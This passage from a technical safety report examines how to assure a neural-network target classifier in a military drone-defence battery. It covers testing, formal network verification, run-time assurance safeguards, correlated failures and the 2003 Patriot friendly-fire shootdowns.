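All of these methods need an *operational profile*, a description of how often each situation arises in use. Suppose that in peacetime ten in every 10,000 civilian tracks come from low-flying helicopters, and that the network mislabels half of these and nothing else. Its failure rate is one in 2,000, which is within a limit of one in 1,000. If war begins and the authorities close the airspace, leaving low-flying ambulance helicopters as the only civilian aircraft, the failure rate rises to one in two, although the network has not changed and the enemy has not tried to deceive it.

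*Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, 2021) summarises a Naval Postgraduate School project that looked for a form of risk analysis in which the probability of an unwanted event can change over time. Current practice assumes that this probability is constant, but hostile action is far more likely in a conflict than in peacetime. The project found no method that accounted for this, and recommended research into one based on game theory.

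Engineers can sometimes reuse evidence when conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces summer traffic in the same city. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult situations make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as the winter evidence grows, and the method does not yet cover changes to the software. It could help when the battery moves from a busy airport to a quiet island, but it is of little use when the battery goes to war, because nobody can claim with 90 per cent confidence that the new conditions are no worse.

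A programme can protect itself better against changes in the mix of scenarios by setting a separate failure-rate limit for each one. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the scenario rates, so it cannot exceed the worst of them, whatever the mix. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends verifying performance separately for each scenario, because networks tend to lose accuracy on rare cases as they gain it on common ones.

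This protection requires a lot of testing. If the engineers define 20 scenarios and want 95 per cent confidence that the network meets a limit of one in 1,000 in all of them at once, they need about 6,000 failure-free trials in each, or 120,000 altogether. At ten passes an hour, testing the low-flying air ambulance scenario alone would take 600 hours of flying. The engineers also have to think of the right scenarios, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check before deployment whether the data cover every important way in which new situations will differ.

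## What formal proof and inspection of a network can show

Testing can only sample the conditions a network will operate in, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input in a chosen set, including tracks nobody has recorded, and accounts for every weight. Proof is therefore the obvious candidate to replace the code analysis that SwCI 1 requires.

### How a network verifier works

A *network verifier* is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs. It proves that no input in the set gives a forbidden output, finds a *counterexample* (an input that does), or runs out of time without an answer.

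The two-unit classifier that mislabelled an air ambulance despite complete MC/DC is a convenient example. Its inputs are speed *v*, in tens of metres per second, and rotor flicker *r*. It labels an object "hostile drone" when its score is above zero.

unit 1 = max(0, r − v)

unit 2 = max(0, v − 5)

score = unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 − 3

Suppose the engineers want to prove that the network never labels an object as hostile if *v* is between 2 and 6 and *r* is between 1 and 4, a range they believe covers slow helicopters. The verifier passes these ranges through the network:

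1. r − v is largest when *r* is 4 and *v* is 2, so unit 1 is at most 2.
2. v − 5 is largest when *v* is 6, so unit 2 is at most 1.
3. The score is therefore at most 2 + 2 × 1 − 3 = 1.

The bound is above zero, so this attempt fails, but the network may still be right. Step 1 assumed a slow object and step 2 assumed a fast one, but no object can be both. The verifier therefore splits the range at *v* = 5, where unit 2 switches on, and recalculates the bounds.

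| Range of v | Unit 1 at most | Unit 2 at most | Score at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 to 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Both bounds are negative, which proves the property for every combination of speed and flicker in the range.

Suppose the engineers extend the range to *v* = 8 because air ambulances often cruise at more than 60 metres per second. The property is then false, and the verifier can return the air ambulance that the coverage tests missed (*v* = 7, *r* = 2) as a counterexample.

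Practical verifiers calculate tighter bounds by tracking how the units depend on one another. Splitting units into on and off cases takes the most computation, because the number of on/off patterns grows quickly with the number of units. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that reduced this computation. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the method temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, corrects them later, and splits the unit into cases only when necessary.

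### The collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* tests its solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. This test was the first well-known success in verifying networks for a real safety problem. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 units and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

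Engineers can write useful rules about these inputs. For example, if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that no turn is needed. A pilot could judge whether this rule makes sense, and it translates into five input ranges and one forbidden output.

The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The verifiers proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample gives engineers an exact situation to examine, but it doesn't mean that two aircraft would collide.

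### What verifiers can handle now

The 2026 competition included 553 networks and 3,618 cases. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. The table below shows some of its results.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Rules about advice to turn | 139 | 47 | 0 |
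| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | A tiny camera movement does not change the label | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small-picture classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Slight changes to pixels do not change the label | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | The same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
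| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The same, for one pixel up to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The National Academies wrote in 2025 that such methods do not scale to large, deep networks. The VGG-16 result makes that look too pessimistic, although it covers only 18 cases. The drone-defence battery's classifier, with perhaps a million weights and 30 measurements per track, is well within the range of network sizes in the table. The battery's language model is outside that range, since such models usually have billions of weights.

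Developers can also train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe one such classifier, which correctly labelled 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small pictures. For 66.0 per cent of the pictures, a verifier could prove that the label stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. Training for changes of up to 8/255 lowered these figures to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

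### The property nobody can write down

The most important property to verify is that the battery never labels a friendly or civilian aircraft as hostile. To use a verifier, engineers would have to specify the set of inputs that represent such aircraft, but they lack the definition of a civilian aircraft that this requires. The National Academies describe the same problem for cameras, where it is unclear how to specify that a picture contains a car.

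Researchers therefore usually prove only that small changes to a known example leave its label the same. For the battery, engineers could prove for each of their 20,000 helicopter tracks that changing every measurement by up to 1 per cent of its range never produces the label "hostile drone". This would be useful evidence that the network can tolerate sensor noise and some kinds of deception.

However, the proofs would cover very little of the space of possible tracks. With 30 measurements, each proof covers a fraction 0.02³⁰ of that space, or about 1 in 10⁵¹, and all 20,000 together cover at most 2 in 10⁴⁷. These figures exaggerate the gap, because most combinations of measurements are physically impossible. A fairer check would be to record new helicopter flights and count how many tracks fall inside a region with a proof, though probably very few would.

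The distances are also small in physical terms. The camera movements in the competition were of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a helicopter turning towards the radar can change many measurements at once.

One way around this is to attach a second network that generates images from a few meaningful inputs. The competition included a system that steers a taxiing aircraft, in which a generator draws the camera view from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. Engineers can then state properties in terms of position and heading instead of pixels, and α,β-CROWN proved 59 of 60 such properties and refuted the other. The battery's engineers could do the same with a generator of radar echoes. But the proof would cover only echoes that the generator can produce, so they would still need to show that those echoes match the real radar's.

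Some rules about the battery's inputs are easy to write, such as never labelling an object faster than 150 metres per second as a small drone. A verifier could check this rule, but a few lines of conventional code could enforce it by overriding the label, which is simpler and probably cheaper. Proof is more useful for rules that compare two inputs. For example, above 50 metres per second, a higher speed should never raise an object's "hostile drone" score. The two-unit network breaks this rule because unit 2 adds to the score as speed increases. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, along with rules of this kind, and seven verifiers settled all 62 cases.

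Kroll and Berzins recommended in 2022 that the Department of Defense investigate how well robustness guarantees work in its own applications before adding them to its safety guidelines. That still seems right. A programme could reasonably accept a proof in place of part of the SwCI 1 code analysis, but only for the properties that engineers have written down.

### Whether to trust the verifier

Verifiers are themselves software and can be wrong. On one competition set of 200 image-recognition cases, the verifier ACT reported a proof for every case, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The set's proposers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's proofs may be correct, but ten of its answers to other cases in the competition were scored as incorrect.

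The word "verified" does not always mean that a proof exists. SobolBox's positive results, for example, come from sampling and are not sound, as its developer acknowledges. A safety reviewer should therefore ask which method produced each result.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds its calculations, and the result can depend on the order in which it does them. If a proof shows only that the score stays below zero, rounding might push it above zero on the battery's own processor. Engineers could prove that the score stays below −0.01 and show separately that rounding errors are smaller than 0.01. They could also verify the C code that will run the network, an approach that *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) supports with 912 test programs.

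In the long term, it is better for the verifier to produce a proof that a second, much simpler program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. A reviewer can then check the proof without reading the verifier's code, which matters more as AI begins to write verifiers. An AI coding tool wrote most of Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, over two months, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

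### Inspecting the network's internals

Engineers can also try to work out what a network relies on. They might find the tracks that produce the highest output from a unit, then set that unit to zero and see which labels change. This could reveal mistakes that the test set shares with the training data.

Kroll and Berzins give a medical example of the value of a readable model. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but doctors rejected it because they could not understand how it reached its predictions. A rule-based model trained for the same purpose treated asthma as a sign of *low* risk. This is medically wrong, but asthma patients in the data had done better because hospitals admitted them immediately, sometimes straight to critical care. Sending them home based on the model's predictions could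 have killed some of them.

The error became obvious only when people with medical knowledge looked at the rule. Inspection can show how a model uses a measurement, but a specialist has to decide whether that use makes sense.

Suppose the battery's developers recorded every drone over a desert and every helicopter near a city. The engineers find a unit in the network that responds to reflections from buildings, and setting its output to zero changes the labels of 300 of the 20,000 helicopter tracks to "hostile drone". The network probably recognises those helicopters partly by the buildings behind them.

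A reviewer could justifiably reject the network on that finding, or require test flights over open country. Finding nothing wrong would justify much less, because the engineers may have missed a combination of units, or a unit that only an unfamiliar aircraft activates. Inspection is therefore better at finding reasons to distrust a network than at showing that it is safe.

Inspection can also suggest properties to prove. Once the engineers know that reflections matter, they can use a verifier to check whether changing only the reflection measurement ever changes the label near a known helicopter track. A proof that it never does would rule out one bad way of recognising helicopters, though it would not define what a helicopter is.

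A simpler option is to start with a model that people can read. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists linear models as easy to interpret and suited to proof, but poor at complex problems. Neural networks handle complex problems well but are hard to interpret and less suited to proof. For pneumonia, later research produced a more readable model that performed about as well as the network. The battery has only 30 measurements per track, so its developers should at least try a readable model before accepting the difficulties of a neural network.

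### Cheaper proofs for conventional code

Proving properties of ordinary software recently became much less laborious. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that the company's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) notes that the proofs concern the compiled code, which is closer to what a processor runs than the source code a reviewer reads.

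The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) cover only 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. They show that the programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, but not that their answers are right.

AI can also help prove that software gives correct answers, if someone has defined which answers are correct. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used AI to prove that cryptographic code matched its mathematical specification. They could take the specification from existing libraries because cryptographers had already written down exactly what the code should compute.

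The battery's inference code is well suited to formal proof because it is short and engineers can specify it precisely. A proof could rule out swapped classes and memory errors more thoroughly than a code review could. The same applies to the launch software and any conventional safeguard. Cost is therefore becoming a weaker reason for leaving out code-level analysis.

Like a code review, such a proof would not show whether the weights are right for recognising air ambulances. AI could also propose thousands of rules about how helicopters look on radar, and a verifier could check the network against each one, but engineers would still need recordings of real helicopters to check whether the rules are true.

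## Lowering the criticality level with independent safeguards

Neither tests nor proofs can show that the drone-defence battery's network will recognise every air ambulance. The programme can instead change the battery so that fewer lives depend on the network's labels, as the US Navy's delivery-robot study recommends. Nagy and Sivapragasam argue that, until better analysis methods exist, the most effective way to increase confidence in learned software is to reduce its safety significance. For functions that could contribute to a catastrophic mishap, they aim for control category 3. They say this is difficult because, in many applications, the learned function may be the only part of the system that examines the data. To reach category 3, designers therefore have to add *safeguards*, mechanisms independent of the learned function that can stop or limit what it does.

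### The order of preference

In its safety standard, the Department of Defense lists five kinds of measure, starting with the most effective:

1. Choose a design or material that removes the hazard.
2. Alter the design to make the mishap less severe or less likely.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the events leading to the mishap.
4. Add warning devices.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

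Engineers move down the list when the measures above are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. They may consider cost, schedule and the weapon's performance. For catastrophic and critical mishaps, they should avoid relying on the fifth kind of measure alone.

The first option for the battery is to remove the network from the launch decision. Written rules would classify the tracks, and the network would only sort recordings for later review. The hazard would remain, because a written rule can also mistake a helicopter for a drone, but reviewers could check the rule.

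The programme would need a weapon that cannot bring down an aircraft to remove the hazard itself. A radio jammer that cuts the link between a drone and its pilot might come close. If the worst result of a wrong label were then a marginal mishap, the network would be at SwCI 3 even if nothing could overrule it. Designers can easily overlook this option because most discussion of learned functions concerns control, although severity counts just as much in the matrix. But a jammer does little against drones that navigate by themselves.

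The second option is to narrow where and when the network may act. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends limits on how long an autonomous function runs, the space it operates in and the movements it can command. For example, the battery might fire automatically only within 3 kilometres of the runway, and only for ten minutes after the crew declares a raid. If one civilian aircraft in 50 enters that zone during those periods, mistaken launches should fall by a factor of 50. The real reduction could be smaller, because low-flying ambulance helicopters are the most likely to enter and may also be the hardest to classify.

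Interlocks, monitors and additional sensors are all measures of the third kind, and the standard does not rank them. It makes sense to start with simple hardware, whose failures engineers understand best, and then consider conventional software and further sensors.

### Interlocks and the example of fuzes

An *interlock* prevents an action unless a condition is met. Mechanical stops could keep the battery's launcher from pointing at the runway's approach path, whatever label the network assigns. Unlike software, a stop or a switch has a failure rate that engineers can estimate. However, the military standard counts programmable logic chips as software, so an interlock built into such a chip needs its own criticality index.

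Weapon designers have long used independent interlocks in fuzes, the devices that set off a warhead. The US fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each of which must prevent unintentional arming by itself. Different physical conditions must release them, and at least one of those conditions must arise only after launch begins. In an artillery shell, the acceleration of firing might release one feature and the shell's spin the other. A dropped shell receives a shock but does not spin, so the fuze stays safe. Under the standard, the probability that the fuze arms or functions before the arming sequence starts must also be no more than about one in a million.

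A fuze that arms only after the missile accelerates is a good model for safeguarding a learned function because its protection does not depend on whether the launch command is correct. If a computer sends an arming signal by mistake while the missile is still in its box, the fuze does not arm because the missile has not accelerated.

The model has an important limit for the battery because an interceptor fired at an air ambulance accelerates just like one fired at a drone, and both features release in either case. The fuze can protect a soldier loading the launcher but not the people in the helicopter, who need a safeguard that uses information about the target.

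### How run-time assurance works

*Run-time assurance* uses simple, verified software to watch a more complex function and override it before it breaks a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the general design. Suppose the battery's interceptors must stay out of an air corridor, even if the object they are chasing flies into it. The safeguard could work as follows:

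1. The *primary function* proposes an action. In this case, the network labels a track as hostile and the missile steers towards it.
2. A *monitor* reads the missile's position and speed and predicts where its wreckage would land if the backup action started now.
3. The monitor compares the prediction with a *switching condition*, such as wreckage coming within a set margin of the corridor.
4. If the condition is met, the *backup action* begins and the missile destroys itself.

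In a vehicle, a further rule determines when the primary function gets control back. Some systems return control as soon as the danger has passed, and others wait until the vehicle completes a manoeuvre or a person resets the system.

The switching condition needs the most thought. Suppose the missile flies at 500 metres per second, self-destruction takes 0.4 seconds, and the wreckage can travel another 1,200 metres. The monitor has to act at least this far from the corridor:

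distance = 500 × 0.4 + 1,200 = 1,400 metres

At 1,300 metres the missile is still outside the corridor, but it may be too late to keep the wreckage out. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that satisfy a limit now and states from which the system can continue to satisfy it. Their example is a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not yet hit anything but cannot stop in time.

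The monitor does not depend on how the primary function works, so engineers do not have to verify the monitor again each time they retrain the network. This is a considerable advantage because retraining makes much of the other evidence out of date. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system but does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary function.

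The Department of Defense's guide on unmanned systems uses the term *deterministic checkpoint* for a point where a person or predictable software reviews a planned action and can stop it. It recommends checkpoints especially where a safety-significant function uses AI and human control is not feasible.

### Evidence from flight

The best-known example of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

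The system's monitor compares the path of a standard recovery with a stored map of the terrain and includes a safety buffer. Its only backup action on the F-16 is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. The system uses a single manoeuvre rather than calculating the best escape for each situation because engineers can verify it in advance and pilots recognise it from their training.

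Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of a gentler design on the X-62A, a modified F-16 for research. Their system does not switch abruptly to a backup action. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The value of λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. The backup action is a level 180-degree turn. The system determines how close the aircraft is to danger by repeatedly calculating whether this turn would still keep it within the limits.

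In September 2024, the team flew 14 test points in five flights. Pilots deliberately tried to break through an altitude floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and the boundary of a closed area, sometimes several at once. The team counted all 14 tests as successes, and the aircraft stayed within the altitude and area limits. It exceeded the acceleration limits by fractions of a g, because the system limited the command and used a simplified model of the aircraft's response. The system also intervened fairly far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down near the limits as the pilot pushed against them.

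A human pilot flew all of these tests, but the result is still relevant to learned controllers because the safeguard uses only the aircraft's state and the command, regardless of what produced the command. AI agents can also fly the X-62A, as *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, and the aircraft has flown in a US research programme on AI air combat. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a learned controller with a collision-avoidance safeguard in a simulation of the X-62A. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) used small drones to demonstrate neural-network controllers under limits on position and velocity.

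The conditions for such tests can be very different from war. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes plans for a flight in which a learned controller would steer a wingman aircraft under run-time assurance. A safety pilot would keep watch throughout, the scenarios would be arranged in advance, and there would be no hostile interference. The drone-defence battery would have to work against an enemy trying to defeat it.

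### Why target identity is harder to check

Auto GCAS can predict a collision because it has a map of the ground. Most monitors check similar physical quantities. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing safety filters for vehicles focus on matters such as avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable surface. The battery's monitor can likewise check whether an object is inside an air corridor or moving too fast to be a small drone, but it has no map that shows which objects are helicopters.

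Devoid and Middendorf describe guardrails as software controls that stop a learned component's output from leaving set limits or departing from an established truth. A guardrail that enforces limits is easy to build for the battery. Checking the output against the truth would require the monitor to already have the object's true identity, in which case the battery would not need the network.

Dividing the monitor into several parts does not solve the problem. Bloomfield and colleagues propose separate guards for the environment, the health of the component and its behaviour. In the battery, these might withhold fire when rain is unusually heavy, when the rotor-flicker value is blank, or when a label keeps changing. If the network confidently labels a helicopter as a drone on a clear day, all three might fail to intervene.

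The Department of Defense's guide also recommends that autonomous functions engage only targets that an authorised person has defined in advance. This helps if the person selects a particular object or place. But if the person selects a class, such as "small hostile drones", the network still determines which objects belong to it.

Designers can get around part of the problem by measuring a physical property that distinguishes most aircraft from most drones. A camera can measure the angle that an object spans, and a laser can measure its distance:

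width = distance × angle in radians

At 2,000 metres, an object that spans 0.006 radians is 12 metres wide, while a one-metre drone spans only 0.0005 radians. A launch controller could block fire at anything wider than 3 metres, and engineers could test that rule without a neural network. The rule would be less reliable for a helicopter flying straight towards the camera, because its body may be only about 2 metres wide and the camera may miss the blurred rotor blades. The rule would also block fire at larger attack drones.

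A transponder code or a flight plan gives different information about the object's identity, but a transponder can fail and an emergency flight may have no plan. A second neural network that recognised helicopters in camera pictures might cover some of these cases. However, it would be another learned function whose worst mishap would be catastrophic, and engineers would face the same difficulties in assuring it.

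### What each change does to the index

The table below starts from the design in which a "hostile drone" label launches an interceptor immediately. Each row changes only the feature shown.

| Change to the battery | Worst mishap from a wrong label | Network's control category | Network's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | Catastrophic | 1 | SwCI 1 |
| Use labels only to sort recordings | Negligible | 4 | SwCI 4 |
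| Replace the missile with a jammer | Marginal, if analysis supports this | 1 | SwCI 3 |
| Limit automatic fire to one zone and ten minutes | Catastrophic | 1 | SwCI 1 |
| Add mechanical stops to the launcher | Catastrophic | 1 | SwCI 1 |
| Add one independent identification check that can cancel a launch | Catastrophic | 2 | SwCI 1 |
| Let a separate controller complete the launch after two independent identification checks | Catastrophic | 3 | SwCI 2 |

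Limiting the firing zone and adding mechanical stops could save more lives than some changes that lower the index. These two measures leave the index unchanged because nothing can correct a wrong label for an aircraft that the battery can still shoot at. A programme also cannot reach category 3 just by counting safeguards, because they have to cover *each* hazardous condition. For example, a speed limit and a no-fire zone are two safeguards, but neither covers a slow helicopter outside the no-fire zone.

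The safeguard also needs a rating. Under the standard, any hardware or software added to mitigate a catastrophic or critical hazard can be a safety-critical item. The launch controller is a clear case because it completes every launch. If a fault made it send a launch command while a soldier was loading, and nothing else could stop the command, its software would be category 1 and SwCI 1.

The new design therefore still contains software at the top level, but this software could be a few hundred lines of conventional code instead of a million weights. Reviewers can read it, test every decision and prove some of its properties, so all 103 tasks in the implementation guide become useful. Designers should resist adding features to the controller, because each one adds code at the top level and a complicated safeguard could become as hard to assure as the function it supervises.

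The Department of Defense's guide on unmanned systems recommends physically and functionally separating safety-significant software. If the controller shared a processor with the network, a memory fault could disable both. The controller and network would also need separate power supplies and information sources wherever possible.

### When the network and the safeguard fail together

Suppose the network labels one civilian aircraft in 100 as a hostile drone, and the safeguard would fail to block a launch at one civilian aircraft in 1,000. The battery fires on an aircraft only if both fail:

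P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(safeguard fails, given that the network has failed)

If the failures are independent, the second probability is one in 1,000 and the combined rate is one in 100,000, but this result depends heavily on independence.

| Share of the network's errors that the safeguard also misses | Combined failure rate per civilian aircraft |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000, if failures are independent | 1 in 100,000 |
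| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last row is the worst possible case for these two components. They cannot fail together more often than the safeguard fails, so the combined rate cannot exceed one in 1,000. A programme with no evidence of independence can still claim that figure if it has measured the safeguard on the same population of aircraft. It gets no credit for the network's accuracy, which seems reasonable when it does not know how the failures are related.

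The low helicopter behind a hill, which can defeat both the network and the transponder check, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that one civilian aircraft in 100 flies there, the network mislabels half of these aircraft, and the safeguard misses 9 per cent of them. Both components work so well for all other aircraft that their overall failure rates are still one in 100 and one in 1,000. The combined rate is then approximately:

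0.01 × 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.00045

This is about one in 2,200, or 45 times the rate for independent failures. Engineers who looked only at the two overall rates would not see the problem.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. The task was similar to the battery's, since the programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran each program on a million test cases. The programs were individually good, and six never failed. But different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult, and in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed on the same input, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. In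 two of those cases, eight programs failed together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a comparison of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, well above chance. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but large and accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different developers. The study did not cover radar classifiers, so the 60 per cent figure does not apply to the battery. The findings do suggest that buying a second model from another company is weak evidence of independence, particularly for checking the battery's written summaries of target information.

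Using different information is more promising than using a different program. A radar classifier and a transponder receiver will probably share fewer failures than two radar classifiers, although they can still share some, as in the hill example. Engineers should look for such common causes before they calculate anything. For the battery, these might include terrain, heavy rain, a power cut, jamming, and an incorrect clock that makes several sensors report the position of the wrong object.

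To be 95 per cent confident that the safeguard misses fewer than one in 100 of the network's errors, engineers need at least 299 independent errors, all caught by the safeguard. If the network makes one error per 100 aircraft, they would have to observe about 30,000 aircraft to collect that many. Testing the whole battery directly against a combined limit of one error in 10,000 aircraft takes about the same number, so measuring the two rates separately and multiplying them does not reduce the testing needed. If the programme already has a large collection of recordings, engineers can search it for the network's errors and fly those situations again with the safeguard switched on.

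### The cost in missed drones

Every safeguard that can block a launch at an aircraft can also block a launch at a real drone. For example, a check might stop 95 per cent of mistaken launches but also block 3 per cent of correct ones. A fair comparison is with the simplest alternative, a higher score threshold for the label "hostile drone".

| Design | Drones engaged out of 1,000 | Civilian aircraft fired on out of 1,000 |
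| --- | --- | --- |
| Score threshold of 0.5, no check | 980 | 20 |
| Score threshold of 0.95, no check | 900 | 1 |
| Score threshold of 0.5, with the check | 951 | 1 |

The check and the higher threshold protect aircraft equally well, but the check lets 51 fewer drones through. This is because the check adds new information about each object, whereas the threshold only changes how cautiously the battery uses the information it already has. The figures are invented, and a poor check could easily do worse than the threshold. A programme should make this comparison before paying for another sensor.

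An enemy can make the safeguards block many more engagements of real drones. If half of 1,000 drones broadcast false civil transponder codes and the check blocks every object with a code, the battery will engage fewer than 500 of the 1,000. The width check is harder to exploit this way because a drone has to carry something large to look as wide as a helicopter.

The developers of Auto GCAS also had to limit unnecessary interventions. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off and lose its protection completely. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable.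 Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground.

The battery's developers could run a similar trial to find out how many blocked launches a crew will tolerate, but they cannot copy Auto GCAS's order of priorities, because holding fire, though a simple backup action, does not leave everyone safe as a pull-up does. An unnecessary pull-up usually takes a few seconds from the pilot's mission, but if the battery holds fire unnecessarily, a drone may reach the airfield and kill people.

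Checks also take time. A drone flying at 40 metres per second covers 320 metres during an eight-second check. If the drone appears from behind a hill and the battery has only five seconds to fire, the check cannot finish. The designers have to choose what the controller does by default when this happens. If it holds fire, the drone gets through. If it launches, the network's label alone triggers the missile in those cases, which puts the network back in category 1.

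## Counting a human operator as a safeguard

Adding a laser rangefinder or a second camera to every drone-defence battery costs money, whereas the crew is already there. A programme that wants its neural network out of the top criticality level may therefore propose an operator as one of the two independent identification checks before launch. The operator would look at the camera image of each track labelled "hostile drone" and confirm or reject the label. If both checks are sound, the network is in control category 3 and at SwCI 2.

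An operator counts as a safeguard only under certain conditions. The operator needs enough time to examine evidence that does not come from the network that produced the label, the authority to refuse, and training that includes convincing wrong labels. Someone must also have measured how often operators miss wrong labels. Policy on human judgement over the use of force may require a programme to have an operator anyway, but having one does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

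### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In 2003 it classified tracks using programmed criteria rather than a learned function, but its crews had much the same job as the battery's operator. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that a person has to authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

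Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. The crew queried the track with *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a radio system that sends a coded question to an aircraft's transponder, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

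The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found many contributory factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were too broad for the threat from Iraq, so a descending Tornado matched them. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault unknown to its crew. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could not see the wider air picture. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command's investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the battery crew had followed existing procedures and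 found no negligence.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Accounts differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

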